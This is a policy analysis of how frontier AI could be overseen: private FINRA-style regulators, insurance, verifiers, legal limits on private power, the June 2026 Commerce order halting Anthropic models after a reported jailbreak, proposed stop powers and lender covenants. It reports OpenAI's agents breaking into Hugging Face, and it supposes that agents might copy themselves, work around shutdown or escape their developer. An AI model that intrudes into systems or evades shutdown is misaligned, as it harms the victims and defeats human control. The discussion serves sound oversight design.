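The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokers must join and fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) sets out how a similar body for AI might work. Thomas first proposed one in April. Google published its own proposal in June, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for one in July. Bloomberg then reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a regulator modelled on FINRA that would report to the SEC.

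In Thomas's design, every company with a model trained on 10²⁶ operations or more would have to join the private body. Models would have to pass safety tests before deployment, even if only the developer's staff would use them. Separate enforcement staff would audit the developer's practices from data selection onwards. A developer that disputed a decision could appeal to the body's board, then to the government supervisor, then to a federal court. This is much stronger than the FRONTIER Act's arrangement, because Alder could not use Model C, even internally, if the model failed a test.

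Members could write lenient rules for themselves. To guard against this, Thomas would give independent governors two or three more seats on the board than industry governors. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. A candidate for an independent seat would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independents. The supervisor could demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline and write its own if the body's response was inadequate. Thomas also expects rivalry to help, since each developer would want its competitors inspected.

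Rivalry is a weaker protection in AI than in finance because FINRA oversees thousands of firms, while there are perhaps five to ten American frontier developers. A group that small can coordinate more easily, and all its members might gain from rules that were cheap for them and expensive for newcomers. Thomas recognises part of this problem and would have the supervisor, not the industry body, decide which companies must join.

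Thomas favors a private body largely because of pay and independence. He puts the cost of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year, which Congress does not let agencies pay. He would fund the body through a charge on companies that supply computing power, so that it would not depend on any single developer. He also argues that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, whereas only the private body's board could remove its own members. Thomas admits that Congress could in principle give a public agency the same money and freedom to hire, but says it never has.

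### Competing private regulators

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets", in which government sets safety outcomes and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the idea and Dean Ball's version, "private governance", which Ball compares to bank supervision. Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation, and the FRONTIER Act's verifiers draw on the same thinking.

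Private regulators would compete with each other, unlike a FINRA-style body, which has a monopoly. One might find a way to test a model in two days when its rivals take two weeks, and win customers by being faster but equally strict. A single body or a government agency would have less reason to look for such improvements.

But a regulator can also win customers by asking for less. To prevent this, Hadfield proposes that government hold private regulators to account for outcomes and withdraw the licences of those that fail. That works where failures are common enough to count. A food hygiene regulator would soon have a record of poisonings, but AI catastrophes should be rare. If a strict regulator's clients together had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a lax one's had a 2% chance, the strict regulator would have a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years and the lax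 one an 82% chance, so government couldn't reliably tell them apart by counting catastrophes.

Government would therefore have to check the private regulators' work directly, by repeating some tests or sending a second firm to the same developer. The FRONTIER Act's extra assessments would allow this, but they would require officials who could tell good work from bad, and a shortage of such officials is one reason for using private regulators.

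### Compulsory insurance

The Institute for Law & AI prefers that developers be required to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated the danger of Model C would lose its own money when it had to pay a claim, while a verifier might lose only a client. The insurer could inspect Alder before selling it a policy, charge less if Alder monitored its agents well, and refuse to renew the policy if Alder did not.

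Relying on insurers to judge safety should work best when claims are fairly frequent, a court can connect the harm to the developer, and the policy covers most of the loss. Break-ins by AI agents might come to meet these conditions. The victims are often companies that can show what an intrusion cost them, and insurers could compare claims across developers with different safeguards. Developers would also have to need the insurance. The largest can do without it today, which is the reason for making it compulsory.

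Insurance works badly for the disasters that frontier laws mainly address. The bill sets the same $1 billion threshold for property damage as the state laws, but CSIS found that specialist AI policies cover at most $50 million per customer. Suppose better monitoring cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss from 1% to 0.5%. Society would gain $5 million a year on average, but an insurer with $50 million at stake would gain only $250,000, a quarter of the salary Thomas quotes for one good engineer. The insurer would therefore have little reason to pay for monitoring, even if it was well worth the cost to society.

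A legislature could require developers to carry far more insurance, but insurers are already withdrawing from AI risks, and perhaps none would sell it. The rule would then shut down even careful developers. Government could pay for losses above some limit, but the insurer would again have no money at risk in the worst cases.

Insurers can also protect themselves by raising premiums, excluding a type of harm from the policy or spreading the risk among other insurers, all of which are cheaper than studying how a developer trains its models. Compulsory insurance is therefore a plausible addition for moderate and repeated harms, but it cannot replace an inspector whose job is to prevent a first catastrophe.

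### When the developer chooses its judge

Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would hire its own verifier. The Institute for Law & AI regards this as the main flaw in such schemes, because a verifier whose income depends on developers has a financial reason to approve them. Keith reports that Utah lawmakers are considering how to prevent such conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their auditors.

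The bill contains several partial answers. The Under Secretary would write rules on conflicts of interest and require verifiers to disclose where their money came from. Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, would report each year on whether verifiers were independent. A lax verifier would also risk the Under Secretary having its findings checked. But none of this would stop Alder from replacing a demanding verifier with a more lenient licensed one.

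It would be simple, and more effective, for the Under Secretary to assign verifiers to developers and pay them from a common fund, financed by a charge like the one Thomas proposes. Developers could still object to a verifier that had worked for a competitor. Assigning verifiers would give up some of the competition that Fathom and Hadfield value, since verifiers would no longer win clients by being better. They could still compete for licences and a larger share of the assignments, with the government judging their quality.

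Insurance only partly avoids the problem, because a developer would choose its insurer too. But a lenient insurer pays for its mistakes, at least up to the limit of the policy.

### The shortage of qualified firms

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the bill he introduced in November with Republican Mike Lawler. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, and a developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deploying the model. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could deploy without waiting for it.

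That last rule protects developers from a slow reviewer, but a shortage of government staff could then let a dangerous model through. The agency would need many of the same scarce experts as private verifiers but could not pay them as much. Its advantage is access to secret intelligence, which matters most for tests of cyberattacks and weapons. The FRONTIER Act would let a verifier subcontract part of an assessment to specialists, so a verifier without security clearances could perhaps hire a firm that has them.

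*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter amuse on X, raises concerns about the effect on competition. If only a few firms qualify as verifiers and each appointment takes months, the wait may have the same effect as a ban. That risk is small under the July text, because only developers that have spent $10 billion need a verifier and a bad opinion does not block a release. It would be much greater under a FINRA-style rule that no model may go into use until it has passed.

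A shortage of verifiers could instead weaken the FRONTIER Act by delaying it. Very large developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one able to take a client. If Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due at the end of June. Even if the Under Secretary licensed a verifier that same day, the duty to hire one would not begin until mid-2028. If no applicant met the standard, the duty would never begin. The bill does not provide for government staff to do the work in the meantime.

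### Approval as a shield from liability

A private approval can have legal effect after a disaster as well as before a release. California's SB 813, which failed, would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state. Connecticut enacted a milder version in 2026, a pilot in which, according to the Institute for Law & AI, the state may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it.

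Supporters can argue that a shield gives developers a reason to accept oversight when no law compels them. But it also encourages them to seek the most lenient verifier, since one certificate may save them billions of dollars in damages. And it removes the pressure of lawsuits even when the certificate is wrong. Connecticut's approach is safer because a court can still examine what the verifier missed.

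The FRONTIER Act gives developers no such shield, but it gives verifiers a very strong one. People could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that had followed the rules could not be guilty of willful misconduct. Without this protection, few firms would enter the business, because one lawsuit over a catastrophe could bankrupt any of them. But a verifier would then have a client to please and almost no damages to fear. The bill prohibits verifiers from knowingly misleading the government, yet the only fines in that section are for developers. The government would have to rely mainly on the threat of revoking a verifier's licence, which is another reason for it to assign the verifier.

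### The rule against private government power

American courts limit how far Congress can hand public power to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers, together with miners' representatives, set working hours and wages that bound the rest of the industry, including the producers' competitors. The Court called the arrangement "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form".

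Congress then passed a coal law that gave public officials the final decision. Local boards of producers proposed minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Supreme Court upheld that scheme in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the private boards worked under the commission. Under the resulting rule, which lawyers call the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may advise, draft and investigate, but a public authority has to keep control of the decision.

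*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024) concerned the timing of that control. FINRA had started a fast-track case to expel Alpine, a brokerage, and expulsion would have put the firm out of business. Alpine could appeal to the SEC, but the expulsion could take effect before the SEC reviewed it. A federal appeals court in Washington held that Alpine would likely succeed in arguing that this was unconstitutional, and barred FINRA from expelling it until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The ruling was preliminary and left the rest of FINRA's work in place.

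For AI, these cases imply that a public agency must be able to review and overturn a private body's binding decisions. If a decision could destroy a company, the review may have to happen before it takes effect. How much this matters depends on the consequences of a private body's refusal to approve a developer.

| Design | Effect of a private refusal | Public decision needed |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act verifier | An adverse opinion, with no binding force of its own | The Commerce Department issues any order |
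| FINRA-style body | The developer may not use or release the model | Approval of every rule, and review before a severe penalty takes effect |
| Competing private regulators | The same, if the law requires a certificate | A fast appeal to an agency that can grant or cancel the certificate |
| Compulsory insurer | The developer may not operate unless another insurer accepts it | Possibly none, though a public insurer of last resort would reduce the risk |

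The FRONTIER Act is legally safest because its verifiers do not give anyone orders. Thomas designs his industry body to comply with the doctrine. The supervisor would have to approve all new rules, and he notes that some courts have indicated it must also be able to edit them. He would leave suspensions of released models and large fines to the supervisor. The case against compulsory insurance is weaker, since an insurer that turns down a customer is making a business decision with its own money. If only one insurer sold the cover, though, its refusal would have much the same effect as an expulsion.

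Prior review can be too slow in an emergency. If agents running Model C were breaking into other companies' systems, a private body could not wait weeks for an agency to review its decision. The private body should instead report the danger to the agency immediately, and the agency should issue the order itself.

The doctrine mainly protects companies from private bodies that are too harsh. The public also needs protection from lenient ones, which the Constitution does not supply, so a sensible statute would let the agency overturn favourable opinions as well as adverse ones. Under the July text, the Under Secretary could order another assessment of Alder, but could not simply reject a verifier's conclusion that Model C was safe enough and require repairs. Trahan's proposed power to order corrections might allow that, if the final wording does not require the verifier's agreement.

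## Who should be able to stop a model or a training run?

An agency that can order repairs may also need to halt a model while the developer makes them. The EU's AI Act gives officials that power, but American AI law does not. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to halt two models anyway.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), an article on legal powers to interrupt dangerous systems, describes Fable 5 as the same model as Claude Mythos 5 with more safeguards. Classifier programs checked each request and diverted those about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which lacked some of these safeguards, only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test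 Fable 5 and approved its release, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

A researcher at Amazon then reported a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive passed the report to officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Because Amazon competes with Anthropic, officials had good reason to have someone else check it.

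On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Business Standard reports that the requirement applied "until further notice" and that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. The company disabled both models for everyone that night.

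More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government on 14 June to lift the restrictions, and Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials the next day. In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported jailbreak, began restoring access on 30 June, and made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July.

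OpenAI faced a milder version of the same pressure. On 26 June it held back the general release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave the model to a small group of partners first. Perez writes that OpenAI complied under protest and released the model widely on 9 July. No statute required the delay. For an informal request like this, no written rule sets when the government can make it or how long the delay can last, and a developer that objects may have nothing to challenge in court.

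### Whether remote access is an export

Lutnick's letter relied on two legal powers. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second, in the department's own regulations, lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China or Russia.

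The law firm Mayer Brown, in an article on Mondaq, doubts that either power extends so far. Fable 5's users never received the model, only its answers to requests they sent over the internet to Anthropic's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the Commerce Department said that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked it. The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, whereas the letter covered every foreigner, including a Canadian engineer in Ohio.

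The government also had a legal argument. American law treats sharing controlled technical knowledge with a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". Reddie explains that if using a powerful model is like receiving such knowledge, a foreign national's access could count as an export even when the model and the user are both in the United States. Mayer Brown also accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services. But that worry doesn't show that Congress granted the power, and the department's three opinions count heavily against its new reading. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down. The models came back through talks and a technical fix rather than a ruling on whether the order was lawful.

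Anthropic objected mainly to the process. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but under "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). The company argued that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It added that officials would halt almost every new frontier release if they applied the same standard to everyone.

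Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and the government published no technical finding that outsiders could compare with Anthropic's account. An independent tester could have run the same jailbreak on Fable 5 and several competing models and reported whether Fable 5 was any more dangerous. Such a test might have ended the dispute sooner, though it would not have answered the legal question.

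### Why everyone lost access

The order covered only foreigners' use of two models, but Anthropic said it could not block foreigners alone at short notice. An email address and a payment card do not prove citizenship, and a single corporate account may serve staff of many nationalities. Since a mistake could bring criminal penalties, the safe way to comply was to switch the models off for everyone. Reddie notes that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic, because it made the order's effects visible to every customer.

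How narrow a stop order can be therefore depends partly on what the developer can shut off separately. If Alder, the invented developer, can disable one function of Model A, a regulator can order it to do that and leave the rest of the service running. If Alder can only shut down the whole model, an order aimed at one function stops everything. A law could require large developers to build finer controls in advance. Controls based on function, like the fix that brought Fable 5 back, seem better than controls based on nationality, which would require the developer to collect identity documents from an enormous number of people.

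In another respect, the order covered too little. Anthropic's American staff could still use both models, and the company could still train a successor. That was reasonable if officials feared misuse by foreign customers. If they had feared that a model was escaping its developer's control, they would have needed an order that restricted internal use.

### The Pentagon's measure against the company

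Three months earlier the Pentagon had acted against Anthropic as a supplier. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, which wanted permission for "all lawful use" of Claude, the company's family of models. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 3 March 2026 the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon then ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

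This measure covered every present and future Anthropic model, but most of the public did not notice. A supply-chain designation controls what the government and its contractors use, and cannot stop a developer from selling a model to a hospital or starting a training run. The main statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, is also meant to be a last resort, so Hegseth had to find that the risk was significant, that removal was necessary for national security, and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The June order covered only two models but did much more damage to ordinary users.

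Hegseth had also used a second statute, which defines risk more narrowly and applies when "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. On 27 August a federal court in California set aside the designation under that statute, because openly enforcing contract terms, as Anthropic had done, was not what Congress had described. The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

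The government won under the broader statute, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled, two to one, that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's intentions, but the majority said the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

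By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the appeals court's decision. The California court's permanent injunction still stands, but it changes little for contractors because the other designation remains in force. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns contractors to treat that designation as binding. Other parts of the federal government may still use Anthropic's products.

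The majority's reading should worry anybody drafting a stop power. A safeguard is designed to prevent a model from doing what a user asks. If officials can treat a safeguard as a security risk because it frustrates them, a developer may come under pressure to remove it. A statute meant to prevent catastrophes should therefore define the dangers that justify an order rather than rely on a phrase such as "national security".

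### What courts require of an order to stop

Perez judges a stop power by what it can physically halt, who may use it, what evidence justifies it and whose knowledge counts. In June, Anthropic could clearly cut off access to its models, but the parties disagreed about the rest. Perez also reviewed forty instruments for governing AI, from Europe, the United States and three Asian countries, and found that similar gaps were common. Seven of the forty contain binding requirements on stopping a system. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may run again.

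American courts have dealt with such questions in other fields. Perez cites the federal workplace safety statute, under which the government must ask a district court to halt an operation that puts workers in imminent danger. If the court acts before hearing from the employer, its order lasts at most five days. The statute also lets essential staff stay to shut down a continuous process safely, since stopping a chemical plant abruptly can cause an accident. Similarly, if Model B is helping to run a hospital, cutting it off without warning may hurt patients, so an order may need to allow time to switch to another system.

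Courts also ask whether a stop is broader than the danger justifies. Perez also cites the moratorium on deepwater drilling after the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. A federal judge blocked it because the government had not adequately explained why the failure of one rig justified stopping the others. By the same logic, a jailbreak of Fable 5 would not by itself justify halting every frontier model, or even every Anthropic model.

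Judges are less demanding when officials invoke national security. The appeals court in Washington found "ample support" for the Pentagon's designation and accepted its fears as reasonable. A right to judicial review may therefore offer little protection unless the bill also specifies how much evidence the court must require.

### The proposed powers

Congress and AI companies have proposed several powers to stop a model or training run since June. The table also includes a blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, because it covers the courts' role in more detail than the other proposals.

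| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's June framework | Amodei's November plan | ARI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | Secretary of Commerce | Department of Homeland Security | A government agency, possibly acting only through a court | A qualified government agency | Senior officials in offices that the statute names |
| What it could stop | Development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model | An AI system | New deployments and, in extreme cases, use of released models | Training, internal use or release | Development, internal use or release |
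| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | Capability to cause catastrophic harm | One of four listed violations | Unacceptable risk, or high capability without matching safeguards | Present or imminent severe harm |
| Standard of proof | A written finding, or a preliminary determination for a provisional order | Not reported | Proof of a listed violation, such as an outside evaluator's finding of significant risk | Left open | Substantial evidence |
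| Duration | About 45 days if provisional, otherwise up to 90 days, renewable | Not reported | Until the developer corrects the violation | Until safeguards are good enough; a separate wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build others | 72 hours, unless the government goes to court |
| Appeal | Fast-track court cases | Not reported | Fast-track judicial review | A defined administrative process, with details left open | A quick court ruling, then ordinary appeals |

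The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would also license private verifiers, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict work on a model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, says this power covers any frontier developer, which would include those that do not need a verifier. PolicyRisk, a website that summarises bills, gives the time limits in the table. It adds that the attorney general could enforce an order in the federal district court in Washington. Violating an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and a deliberate violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

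The trigger is less precise than the penalties. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which does not settle how soon or how likely the harm must be. The secretary must give reasons in a written finding, but that requirement does not set a level of certainty. If Anthropic's description of the June jailbreak was right, it would probably not have qualified, because minor software flaws are far from mass casualties or $1 billion of damage. The office that issued the June order would hold this power, so much would depend on how strictly a court read "impending".

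The AI Kill Switch Act goes further in one respect. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways to suspend those systems or cut off users, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order the shutdown of systems it judged capable of causing "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. That test is very broad, because a model with detailed knowledge of viruses may be capable of helping to cause an epidemic even if its safeguards work well. If officials could ignore the safeguards, they might be able to shut down any leading model whenever they chose.

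The duty to maintain a means of shutdown is the better half of the bill. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported AI incidents and retained 1,213 of them. In roughly 80% of those, nobody stopped the system. With deepfakes and fraud, somebody could usually have intervened but lacked clear authority. With robots, vehicles and AI agents, mostly the technical means to intervene was missing. A new legal power over agents would not help much if their developer had no reliable way to halt them.

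### Anthropic's framework and the fear of discretion

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) gives legislators several options. An agency could seek fines, a ban on deploying further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. It could do so if a developer failed to publish its risk reports or complete its outside evaluation, or if the evaluator was unqualified, was not independent enough, or had too little time or access. It could also do so if the developer's own assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards in use.

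One option would forbid the agency to rely on its own assessment of risk. Another would require it to sue for any remedy, though in an emergency it could impose temporary measures that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld them. A third would require it to treat equally capable models alike. This third rule would have been useful in June, because the government would have had to restrict any other public models that could find the flaws that the jailbroken Fable 5 found, or explain why it treated them differently.

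The ban on independent judgement is harder to defend. Suppose an intelligence agency learned that a foreign government was about to steal Model C. No evaluator would have reported the plot, and Alder might have filed every document on time, so the regulator could do nothing. A developer that chose a lenient evaluator would also be safe from an order. Anthropic partly anticipates this by suggesting that an agency rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. It would be simpler to let officials act on their own evidence for a few days and then require outside confirmation.

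ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes an emergency order that would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The order would then stay in force while the court decided, but only for a fixed period. To uphold it, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. In American law, "substantial evidence" means enough for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, which is less than proof that the harm is more likely than not. This standard would let the government stop a fairly unlikely disaster, but not a purely speculative one.

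### Amodei's plan for training

Anthropic's June framework is mainly about deployment. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's accompanying essay, proposes regulation based on aviation. Regulators would test AI models as they test aircraft and could block or reverse a release, but only for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that made those dangers worse.

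By 30 November Amodei wanted the government to be able to stop training as well. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes his proposal to let officials block releases, "internal frontier training" and internal use that present an unacceptable risk. An agency would also set capability thresholds, each with safety and security requirements, and block any model that crossed a threshold without meeting its requirements. The danger would not have to be imminent. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Hot Air, 2026), an opinion piece hostile to the plan, reports that Amodei named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as a suitable agency. The centre is part of the Commerce Department, so his plan, like the FRONTIER Act, would give the power to the department that acted in June.

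The plan's most unusual element is a compulsory wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a developer could use a significantly more capable model to improve later frontier models. The agency could lengthen the wait substantially, and work on safety or security would probably be exempt. If Alder finished training Model C on 1 March, its engineers could not use Model C to design or train the next model until 30 April at the earliest. They could still use an older model for that work, and Alder could sell Model C in the meantime if it passed its tests.

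The wait is meant to prevent a chain in which each model quickly builds a better one and people lose track of what is changing. METR recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Its researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A fixed wait has an advantage over a stop order because no official has to prove danger first. It is also hard to use as a punishment because it applies to everyone.

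Enforcement would be difficult. Code that Model C writes for a safety experiment might also speed up training, and an inspector would have to decide which purpose counted. A developer might also improve its models in many small steps, with no model "significantly" more capable than the last, so the rule's baseline would need to be the model in use when the last wait ended. Somebody inside the company would also need to see how engineers used Model C from day to day.

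Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself. It has also postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, which Amodei calls a proactive step and not a response to any incident. These choices show that a delay is possible, at least for a company that sets its own dates, but not that 60 days would be enough to find a hidden fault. Amodei presents the 60-day figure as a starting point.

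In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Some critics think the plan fails because it rejects a pause. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports much of the plan but doubts that its tests and audits would have any force.

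Hot Air makes the opposite complaint, that the plan would bind American laboratories but not Chinese ones, and would suit Anthropic by holding back its competitors. Amodei answers the first point by proposing to combine domestic limits with tighter controls on chips, remote access to data centres and theft of model weights. Those measures might slow Chinese developers but would not subject them to the rules. The second point has some force, since a company that already waits 14 days would find a compulsory wait easier to accept than a competitor that does not wait. Hot Air also objects that Anthropic's sample legislation sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, far below today's frontier. The published June framework adds a financial test of $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending, which would exempt most small companies.

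### Delay, abuse and harm that nobody can undo

The case for letting officials act quickly depends on what they would be stopping. If Alder publishes Model C's weights, no later order can retrieve them. A developer can usually resume a paused training run from the last saved version, because it saves its progress regularly. Alder can also switch Model B back on after a halt, but a hospital that uses the model can't recover the days it spent without it. Officials should therefore need less evidence to delay the release of weights or pause a training run than to withdraw a model that many people rely on.

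The cost of an order also depends on how long it lasts. Anthropic's computing for purposes other than serving customers cost roughly $36 million a day in the first half of 2026. If an order idled all of it, a 72-hour halt would cost about $108 million and a 45-day halt about $1.6 billion. If the feared disaster would cause $10 billion of damage, the short halt would need about a 1% chance of preventing it to be worth the cost, and the long one about a 16% chance. An order against one training run would cost less, since the developer could use the chips for something else, although it might also fall behind competitors. These figures support letting officials order a three-day halt on weak evidence, but the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders seem too long to rest on only a preliminary determination.

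Requiring a court order before any halt would be too slow for some incidents. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face over about three days in July. But the risk of abuse is also real. Within four months, two departments of the same administration acted against one company, and a court found that one of them had retaliated against it for its opinions. A president who wanted to punish a developer could do so more easily with a broad emergency power than with export controls that may not apply.

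ARI's 72-hour limit deals with most of this problem, because officials would soon have to defend a vindictive order before a judge. It would work better if technical staff had to sign a finding before the official acted, and if the order stated what the developer must do to restart. Business Standard's account of the June letter mentions a procedure for licence applications but no technical condition for lifting the requirement, so Anthropic had to negotiate one. Evaluators already working inside the developer could give the court evidence within days. Without them, a judge would have to choose between the government's experts and the company's.

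Even a lawful and well-timed order may fail to stop an AI agent. Hugging Face's own defences ended the July intrusion before anyone there knew where it came from, so no official could have named a company in an order. Agents may also copy themselves, use other companies' services or work around attempts to shut them down. Perez therefore proposes that developers maintain a way to halt an agent at every point where that is possible, and that the government have emergency authority over the infrastructure it runs on. If Model C escaped from Alder, an order to Alder might reach only the copies on Alder's account. The cloud company would also need an order, and a way to shut down the machines running the model without cutting off its other customers.

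## How much control do lenders gain, and what happens in insolvency?

Even without statutory power, a lender can halt a developer's work by repossessing its chips or demanding repayment. These rights matter little while the developer pays its debts, but they become very strong when it runs short of money. If the developer then goes bankrupt, a court may have to approve a new owner for its model weights.

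### How a loan contract gives a lender power

A covenant may require a borrower to do something, such as send the lender quarterly accounts, or forbid something, such as selling a major business or pledging property to another lender. A financial covenant sets a minimum or maximum for one of the borrower's financial figures.

SpaceX's $20 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan from March 2026, has covenants of each type. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the filing for its share sale, the loan restricts borrowing by subsidiaries and changes in the nature of the business. It also bars SpaceX from moving its Starlink satellite assets out of the group. Net debt may not normally exceed 3.75 times yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation.

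That limit was some way off. SpaceX had about $29.1 billion of debt and $15.9 billion of cash at the end of March. The loan's formula subtracts 85% of the cash, which leaves about $15.6 billion. Adjusted earnings over the previous 12 months were about $6 billion, so the ratio was roughly 2.6, and earnings would have had to fall by about 30% to break the covenant. (The loan has its own definition of earnings, so these figures are approximate.)

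SpaceX's AI business lost $609 million on this measure in the first quarter, while its satellite internet business earned $2.1 billion. A government order to stop work on Grok, its AI model, would therefore be unlikely to make SpaceX break the covenant, but a serious fault in the satellites might. Anthropic has no other business, so a long halt could affect every financial promise it has made.

Breaking a covenant usually puts the borrower in default, sometimes after a period to fix the problem. The lender can then refuse to advance more money or "accelerate" the loan, which means demanding full repayment immediately. Few borrowers can pay at once. Their other loans often have cross-default clauses, which let those lenders declare a default too, so one missed payment can threaten the whole company.

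Lenders mostly use acceleration as a threat. *The Lost Promise of Private Ordering* (Hwang, Nili and McClane, 2024) explains that lenders rarely carry it out and typically forgive the breach in return for corrective action. In March, SpaceX's banks waived "certain specified defaults" on a $1.5 billion credit line and changed its covenants to match the bridge loan (SpaceX, *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Waiver*, 2026). SpaceX had not drawn on the line, so the banks had little money at risk.

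### What happens after a breach

Chava and Roberts (2008), in *How Does Financing Impact Investment?*, measured the effect of this power by comparing companies just on either side of a covenant limit. A company slightly below the limit is much like one slightly above it, except that its lender has gained the right to intervene. They studied American loans from 1994 to 2005 with limits on net worth or on the ratio of short-term assets to short-term debts. After a breach, quarterly investment fell by about 1% of the company's capital, or roughly 13% of its previous level.

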